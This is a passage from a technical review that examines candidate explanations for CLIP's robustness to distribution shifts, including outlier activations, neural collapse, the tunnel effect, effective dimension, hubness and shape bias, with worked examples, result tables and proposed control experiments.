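The increase in local complexity supports the claim about boundaries. In the MNIST network, removing the dominant activation from the last layer's input also raised the number of linear regions in a two-dimensional slice from 3,083 to 4,558.

The drop in consistency is harder to interpret because a damaged network often has smaller gaps between its top class scores, which alone makes its predictions easier to change. In the ViT-Tiny, consistency fell by 45% of its original value and accuracy by 17%, so attacks became more effective relative to the loss of accuracy. The random control doesn't rule out general damage as the cause, because it hardly damaged the network. A better control would remove other activations until accuracy also fell to about 59%, then compare consistency. Replacing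 the massive activations with their averages would show whether only their constant part matters.

The ViT-Tiny result may also be based on few images. The percentages for the unmodified network and for the one without its largest activations are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of 128 images. Consistency would then have fallen from 51 images to 28. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, but a sample this small can't give a precise estimate of its size.

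None of this tests robustness to the five shifts. The training curves for the image networks other than the MNIST one use an attack radius of 0.0025. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, while the ImageNet attacks on CLIP allowed eight steps. Sketches differ from photographs by far more than that, and nobody chose the differences to mislead the network. CLIP also fits the argument poorly, since its ViT-L has massive activations but CLIP models generally have no advantage under adversarial attack.

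### Testing the link in CLIP

Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing whether large activations make CLIP robust. They removed high-norm patches from an OpenCLIP model and restored the patches' constant effect, but they measured accuracy on ImageNet, not on the five shifts. Schrodi and colleagues removed large output coordinates but didn't test the shifts either. Crabbé and colleagues pruned the classifier's most important direction last.

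One could extend the experiment by Jiang and colleagues by running four versions of the same ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and all five shifts:

1. The original model.
2. A model without the register neurons' activations.
3. A model without them but with the constant attention bias, calculated from ImageNet photographs only.
4. A model with other neurons removed until its ImageNet accuracy matches that of the second version.

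Removing the register neurons would almost certainly lower accuracy on the shifts, because it lowers ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. The trend for ImageNet models predicts 31% on the shifts for a model with 71.3% on ImageNet, and 21% for one with 55.6%. A drop of 10 points on the shifts would leave effective robustness (ER) unchanged, and a larger drop would mean a loss of robustness. The fourth version would show whether other equally severe damage has the same effect. If the constant bias restored accuracy on ImageNet but not on sketches, the large activations would have to contribute something that varies with the image.

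Outlier features in the final layer need a separate test. Suppose coordinate $i$ of the activation vector has the same value $c$ for every image, and let $r$ be the rest of the vector. Dividing by the length of the image vector doesn't change which class wins, so the zero-shot classifier chooses the class $k$ with the largest

$$r^\top \hat{t}_k + c\,\hat{t}_{k,i},$$

where $\hat{t}_k$ is the text vector for class $k$, scaled to length one. The outlier adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each class, and has no effect at all if every class name has the same value in that coordinate. In a real model, one could replace the outlier coordinates with their averages over ImageNet photographs and leave the text vectors and everything else alone. If ER stayed the same, any variation in those coordinates from image to image would be irrelevant to robustness. Setting the coordinates to zero, again without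 rescaling, would then show whether the fixed bonuses matter.

These interventions all alter a trained model, which may depend on its large activations even if they don't make it more robust. One could avoid this problem by training two CLIP models on the same web data, one with Adam and the other with the method that removed outliers from the language models (OrthoAdam plus changes to attention and normalisation). If the method also works for CLIP, only the first model would have outlier features. Under the simplest form of the common-cause hypothesis, both would be equally robust.

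## Class clusters, dimension and shape bias

Outlier features and privileged directions each concern a small part of the activation vector. Other properties describe the whole representation, such as how tightly it clusters images of the same class. Researchers have linked several of these properties to how well a network performs on new data, but few have compared CLIP with supervised ImageNet models.

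### Neural collapse

A supervised network usually keeps training long after it classifies its training images correctly, because the loss still falls a little as the correct class's lead grows. During this phase, the activation vectors of each class contract towards their average, and the class averages spread out until they are equally far apart. Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. In its complete form, each class's row of $W$ also points towards that class's average, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest average.

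The usual measure of the contraction compares the variation within classes with the variation between them. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the activation vector of image $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the average for that class, $\mu_G$ the average over all classes, and $C$ the number of classes. Then

$$\Sigma_W = \underset{i,c}{\text{Avg}}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \underset{c}{\text{Avg}}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top, \qquad \text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

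The symbol $\dagger$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse. Suppose two photographs of whippets have the activation vectors (3, 2) and (5, −2), and two photographs of teapots have (−3, 2) and (−5, −2).

1. The class averages are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and the overall average is (0, 0).
2. Along the first coordinate, every image is 1 away from its class average, so the within-class variance is 1. The class averages are 4 away from the overall average, so the between-class variance is 16.
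3. NC1 is 1/16 divided by the two classes, or about 0.03.
4. If further training moves the first coordinates to 3.9 and 4.1 for whippets and to −3.9 and −4.1 for teapots, the within-class variance falls to 0.01 and NC1 to about 0.0003.

The second coordinate has no effect on NC1 because both classes average zero there. A network can therefore have a very low NC1 and still distinguish images of the same class along directions that don't separate the class averages. With 100 classes and 512 coordinates, at least 413 directions have no effect on NC1, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes there may be none.

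Collapse could plausibly hurt robustness by discarding information that is redundant on ImageNet. If the coat alone identifies a whippet in a photograph, training doesn't need to preserve the dog's outline, but a sketch keeps the outline and not the coat. A fully collapsed encoder gives every training photograph of a whippet the same vector. If it also mapped sketches of whippets to that vector, it would be perfectly robust to the change from photographs to sketches. The effect of collapse on robustness therefore depends on where the encoder puts the shifted images.

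### Collapse in CLIP and supervised models

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, compared CLIP and supervised ResNet-50s trained from scratch on the same images. The images came from ImageNet-Captions and LAIONet, a subset of LAION-400M whose captions match ImageNet's class names. They gave the supervised models CLIP's light image augmentation, normalised vectors and learned temperature. They call a model robust if its accuracy on a class depends little on how many training images that class has, which differs from robustness to the five shifts.

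They conclude that training with language, especially with more descriptive captions, preserves more variation within classes. On LAIONet, CLIP models trained with a frozen, pretrained CLIP text encoder preserved this variation well. Supervised models did not, even when their classifier came from the same text encoder.

Part of the explanation may be that CLIP trains on a different set of classes at each step. A batch of 1,024 images from ImageNet-Captions covers only about 600 of the thousand classes. When Wen and colleagues limited a supervised model to a random subset of classes at each training step, its predictions became less biased towards the common classes, and subsets of about 100 worked best. They suggest that having fewer competing classes keeps training from distorting the vectors of common classes too much. This change would also be a convenient way to weaken collapse in a supervised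 model and measure its effective robustness (ER).

Within-class variation may still fail to distinguish robust models from non-robust ones. ImageNet-Captions CLIP has no effective robustness, and neither does the version that Fang and colleagues trained with OpenAI's text encoder fixed. The results on captions suggest that both models also preserve more within-class variation than a supervised classifier, and measuring NC1 in Fang and colleagues' models would settle whether they do. If so, the extra variation comes from training with language, as a high concept count seems to.

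### Compression in the later layers

Collapse can also begin before the last layer. According to the tunnel effect hypothesis, proposed in 2023, the early layers of a large network extract useful features, and the remaining layers (the "tunnel") mostly compress them and make them less useful for other data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general this is. They trained linear classifiers on the output of each layer, 8,604 classifiers in all for 64 supervised networks. They then computed how much accuracy on a new dataset survives to the end of the network:

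$$r = 100\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy from the last hidden layer}}{\text{accuracy from the best layer}}.$$

If accuracy is 60% using the best layer and 45% using the last hidden layer, $r$ is 75%. When $r$ was averaged over eight new datasets, 39 of the 64 networks fell below 80%, the study's threshold for a strong tunnel, and four had practically no tunnel.

Varied training data weakened the tunnel. Random cropping and flipping raised the average $r$ from 64% to 78%. With the total fixed at 10,000 images, training on 100 classes instead of 10 also helped a lot, whereas adding more images per class made relatively little difference. Deeper networks did worse, and $r$ fell from 89% in an 11-layer network to 69% in a 17-layer version of the same design. These results fit the earlier evidence that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. They also suggest that CLIP should compress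 its features little, because each batch in effect contains thousands of classes, but none of the networks was a CLIP encoder.

Another result makes compression an unlikely explanation for the robustness gap. Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used models trained on the full ImageNet, including supervised ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B models. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had only a weak one. The supervised ViT-B/16 that Crabbé and colleagues tested has an ER of only about 2 points. If it resembles the ViT-B that Harun and colleagues examined, a supervised model can keep its features useful to the end of the network and still lack robustness.

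The apparent contradiction may come from how the study measures generalisation. Its linear classifiers are trained on labelled images from each new dataset, including the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R. A model's ER depends on a classifier that uses no labelled images from the new dataset. An encoder could keep all the information needed to recognise a painted whippet but arrange it so that a classifier trained on photographs can't use it.

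### Changing the amount of collapse

A year later, an overlapping group intervened on collapse directly. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, added a penalty that pushes each image's vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{i\neq n}\lVert \bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert_2\Big),$$

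where $\bar z_n$ is the vector of image $n$ scaled to length one and $N$ is the batch size. If two vectors coincide, the penalty is infinite, so the classes can't contract to single points. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using averages over many images, with a method that treats each image separately. Behind the encoder they placed two fixed layers designed to encourage collapse, because tight clusters make it easier to detect images that belong to none of the known classes.

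Another experiment used networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and again measured the error of new classifiers on eight other datasets. The table shows the results for a standard network and for the encoder of the modified one.

| Network | NC1, standard | NC1, modified | Error on new datasets, standard | Error, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 49.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 49.4% | 47.7% |
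| ViT-Tiny | 2.47 | 5.77 | 52.7% | 52.6% |

Collapse became weaker in all three networks, but only VGG17 improved much. In the ViT-Tiny, NC1 more than doubled but the error stayed the same. Replacing batch normalisation could explain the difference, because vision transformers don't use it. In a separate comparison on VGG17, this replacement lowered the error from 52.0% to 41.9%, a larger improvement than the whole method made over the standard network. It also raised NC1 from 1.4 to 2.2, so Harun and colleagues attribute the improvement to weaker collapse. But batch normalisation applies averages from the training photographs to images with different statistics, which could by itself hurt performance on new data.

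Neural collapse has thus been tested by intervention, unlike most of the other candidates, but the test measured transfer to new datasets with newly trained classifiers. It hasn't passed the causal test for robustness to the five shifts. None of these studies ranks zero-shot models by NC1, and the comparison between CLIP and supervised models still needs the ImageNet-Captions control.

### Effective dimension

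Collapse reduces the variation within classes, while effective dimension describes the variation in the whole representation. To calculate it, one takes the covariance matrix of the activation vectors over many images. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. One common measure, the participation ratio, is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

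Four directions with equal variances of 4 give $16^2/64$, or 4. Variances of 13, 1, 1 and 1 have the same sum but give $16^2/172$, or about 1.5, because most of the variance lies along one direction. Rotating the space can change kurtosis but not this measure.

A high effective dimension doesn't necessarily mean that an encoder is robust, because a collapsed encoder can have one too. Complete collapse on ImageNet would put the thousand class averages at equal distances from each other, which requires 999 directions with equal variances. The effective dimension would then be 999, although the encoder couldn't distinguish any two images of the same class. With 100 classes, it would be 99. Harun and colleagues found that their penalty raised the rank of the encoder's vectors, a related measure, but they trained on 100 classes, so the result might not carry over to ImageNet's thousand.

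Levi and Gilboa provide indirect evidence about CLIP's effective dimension. In the ViT-B/32 they studied, a few of the 512 coordinates vary much more than the rest, and many are strongly correlated. Both facts imply an effective dimension below 512, but they don't determine its value.

The participation ratio also depends heavily on whether one first subtracts the average vector, as the covariance does. This encoder's average vector accounts for about 47% of the mean squared length of its image vectors. If one leaves it in, the participation ratio can't exceed $1/0.47^2$, or about 4.5, however much the vectors vary around the average. Two studies could therefore report very different values for the same model.

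These two papers don't compare a zero-shot encoder with a supervised one or relate dimension to accuracy on the five shifts. On this evidence, effective dimension has passed none of the three tests. A useful comparison would measure effective dimension on the same ImageNet images, with the average subtracted, for CLIP, a supervised model and ImageNet-Captions CLIP with the same encoder.

### The shape of CLIP's embedding space

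Levi and Gilboa describe the image vectors of their ViT-B/32, before scaling to length one, as lying on a thin ellipsoidal shell. The vectors of typical photographs lie about 7.6 from the average vector, with a standard deviation of only about 0.4, so hardly any are near the centre. The shell is ellipsoidal because the coordinates vary by different amounts, and tilted because they are correlated. Its centre is far from the origin. The text vectors form a second such shell, separated from the first by the modality gap.

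To explain why the shells are off-centre, Levi and Gilboa moved the image vectors along the line through the origin and their average, and recalculated CLIP's loss on 5,000 captioned photographs. Moving the vectors towards the origin lowered the loss for pairs the model matched correctly but raised it for the other pairs. The total loss was lowest near where training had placed the vectors. When all the vectors share a large component, their cosines differ less, so the model is less confident. This helps when several images in a batch fit the same caption, because CLIP's loss counts all but one of them as wrong.

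An image's conformity is its average cosine similarity with all the other images, which is almost exactly proportional to its cosine similarity with the average image vector. Images of common subjects have higher conformity than images of rare ones. If drawings are less common than photographs in CLIP's training data, they might have lower conformity, and one could test whether lower conformity helps the model recognise them.

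It isn't clear that any of this is specific to robust models. Vectors with many coordinates tend to lie on a thin shell around their average, whatever produced them. An ordinary ResNet outputs averages of values that are never negative, so its vectors aren't centred on the origin either. Levi and Gilboa's measurements come from one CLIP encoder and a collection of everyday photographs, and they are not enough for any of the three tests.

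### Hubness

In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, are often among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubness measures how strongly these points dominate. If a class name acts as a hub in zero-shot classification, the model would assign it to images of other classes.

Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMP*, connect low hubness with robustness. CLIMP is a CLIP model that replaces both transformers with Mamba networks, which process their input as a sequence and need less memory for large images. The team trained two versions of it and several transformer models on the same 12 million captioned images, all starting from an image encoder already trained on ImageNet. The table shows hubness on a set of captioned photographs, and then average accuracy (%) on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-O. The last column, calculated from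 the published scores, is the average without ImageNet-O, which isn't one of the five shifts and shows objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

| Model | Image hubness | Text hubness | Average of all five | Without ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMP, Mamba-1 text encoder | 1.01 | 1.15 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| CLIMP, Mamba-2 text encoder | 1.01 | 1.13 | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| RoPE-ViT | 1.04 | 1.25 | 33.2 | 31.5 |
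| FlexViT | 1.19 | 1.23 | 30.8 | 29.0 |
| NaFlex | 0.93 | 1.24 | 30.0 | 27.9 |

The two CLIMP models have the lowest text hubness and the highest averages, and Shabtay and colleagues write that the lower hubness "may contribute" to robustness. The link is weak even in their own results. NaFlex has the lowest image hubness but also the lowest accuracy. RoPE-ViT has the highest text hubness, but its average is level with that of the Mamba-2 version of CLIMP when ImageNet-O is excluded.

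These averages also aren't adjusted for ImageNet accuracy. The Mamba-2 version scores 43.5% on ImageNet and RoPE-ViT 40.7%, so on the four remaining shifts they keep about 73% and 77% of their ImageNet accuracy, respectively. By that ratio, RoPE-ViT, which has more text hubness, is slightly more robust.

Text hubness can't be compared between zero-shot and supervised models, because supervised models have no text vectors. Image hubness could be, but *CLIMP* measures it only for models trained with captions. Among those models, neither kind of hubness gives a convincing ranking, and the comparison doesn't vary hubness while keeping the rest of the model the same.

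### Shape bias

A person can recognise a cat from its outline, while an image classifier may rely more on its fur. Geirhos and colleagues introduced a test for this in 2018, using pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Such cue-conflict images have two defensible answers, and the shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}.$$

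Suppose a model is tested on 100 of these images and predicts the shape's class for 30, the texture's class for 20 and some other class for 50. Its shape bias is 30/(30 + 20), or 0.6. The ratio leaves out the other 50 images, so a model can have a high shape bias and still recognise few of the shapes.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 models not trained on image-text pairs. As a group, the zero-shot models had the strongest shape bias, including those with convolutional encoders, which usually favour texture.

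However, a large enough supervised model can come close. Vishniakov and colleagues measured the shape bias of several sizes of both kinds of model, shown here in percent.

| Model | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 33.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | 45.9 | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| ViT, supervised | 39.8 | 51.3 | 57.1 |
| ViT, CLIP | 46.4 | 53.9 | 58.5 |

CLIP has the stronger shape bias in every pair. Its lead grows with model size for the ConvNeXts, from about 13 points to 26, but shrinks for the vision transformers, from about 7 points to 1. The supervised models were also trained on ImageNet-21K, and the larger CLIP models on more data than the base ones. The largest supervised ViT has a clearly stronger shape bias than the base CLIP models, and a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, which Vishniakov and colleagues cite from another study, reaches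 87%, so no single threshold for shape bias would identify the CLIP models.

Shape bias is also a poor guide to which zero-shot models are more robust. Tu and colleagues report a shape bias of 0.575 for a CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.473 for a ViT-B/16. Effective robustness (ER) doesn't follow that order. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has an ER of 24 points and its ViT-B/16 has 31, while the versions trained on LAION-2B are about equal.

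### Shape bias and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers both shape bias and robustness, but the size of the drop depends on the method. Tu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with the usual classification loss, fine-tuning with CLIP's own contrastive loss, and two methods that leave the image encoder unchanged. These two are CoOp, which learns better wording for the class names, and Tip-Adapter, which adds a small module after the encoder.

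| Fine-tuning method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.575 | 0.473 |
| Classification loss | 0.401 | 0.345 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.561 | 0.448 |
| CoOp | 0.549 | 0.472 |
| Tip-Adapter | 0.579 | 0.487 |

Training on the same ImageNet photographs with the contrastive loss instead of the classification loss keeps nearly all of the shape bias. Tu and colleagues infer that the photographs are probably not the main cause of the decline in shape bias, and that matching images with text may sustain it. ImageNet-Captions CLIP would be a good test of this. If it has a strong shape bias but no effective robustness, the bias comes from training with text and isn't enough for robustness.

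Image resolution also affects shape bias. In all seven pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models, the one fine-tuned on larger images had a weaker shape bias. For a ViT-L/14 pretrained on LAION, the bias was 0.41 with images 336 pixels wide and 0.47 with 224 pixels. Both models score 88% on ImageNet, but on Stylized ImageNet, where the original textures are missing, the 336-pixel model scores 27% and the 224-pixel model 31%. This would be expected if shape bias helps when texture is unreliable. But Stylized ImageNet resembles the cue-conflict test so closely that the two results are hardly independent, and Tu and colleagues only suggest that losing shape bias may lower ER.

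### Whether shape bias explains the gains on drawings

Sketches and many renditions keep an object's outline but not its texture, so a model that relies on shape should do well on them. CLIP's advantage over strong supervised models is most consistent on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which contain such images. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* finds some support for the idea that shape bias helps on these images, among models trained only on ImageNet. The best results on pictures without ImageNet's textures came from adversarially trained models that gave shape and texture about equal weight. For generalisation as a whole, the only regular pattern the study found was that models with more shape bias had lower ImageNet accuracy. It disputes the earlier claim that increasing shape bias makes models more robust in general.

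The other shifts don't fit a shape explanation as well. ObjectNet's photographs show objects with their normal textures, yet zero-shot CLIP leads a supervised ResNet-101 by 40 points on ObjectNet, compared with 35 on ImageNet-Sketch. Tu and colleagues also used the annotations in ImageNet-X to compare each model's accuracy on each kind of unusual photograph with its overall accuracy. CLIP did relatively well on objects with an unusual texture, but also on objects with an unusual shape, which should have given more trouble to a model that simply preferred shape to texture. It did relatively badly on unusual poses and partly visible objects.

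Even for drawings, it is unclear whether shape bias causes the higher accuracy. Cue-conflict images are artificial pictures with altered surfaces, so a model that has seen many drawings and paintings may be better at finding the shape in them. In that case, the web data would explain both the shape bias and the accuracy on sketches. Comparing the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained with and without renditions would help test this. If removing the renditions also removes the shape bias, the bias probably comes from having seen drawings.

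A second check would compare the largest supervised and CLIP vision transformers that Vishniakov and colleagues tested, which have nearly the same shape bias (57% and 59%). If shape bias were the main reason for CLIP's advantage on drawings, these two models should have about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. So far, shape bias separates zero-shot models from supervised ones only on average, and it hasn't passed the ranking test or the causal one.
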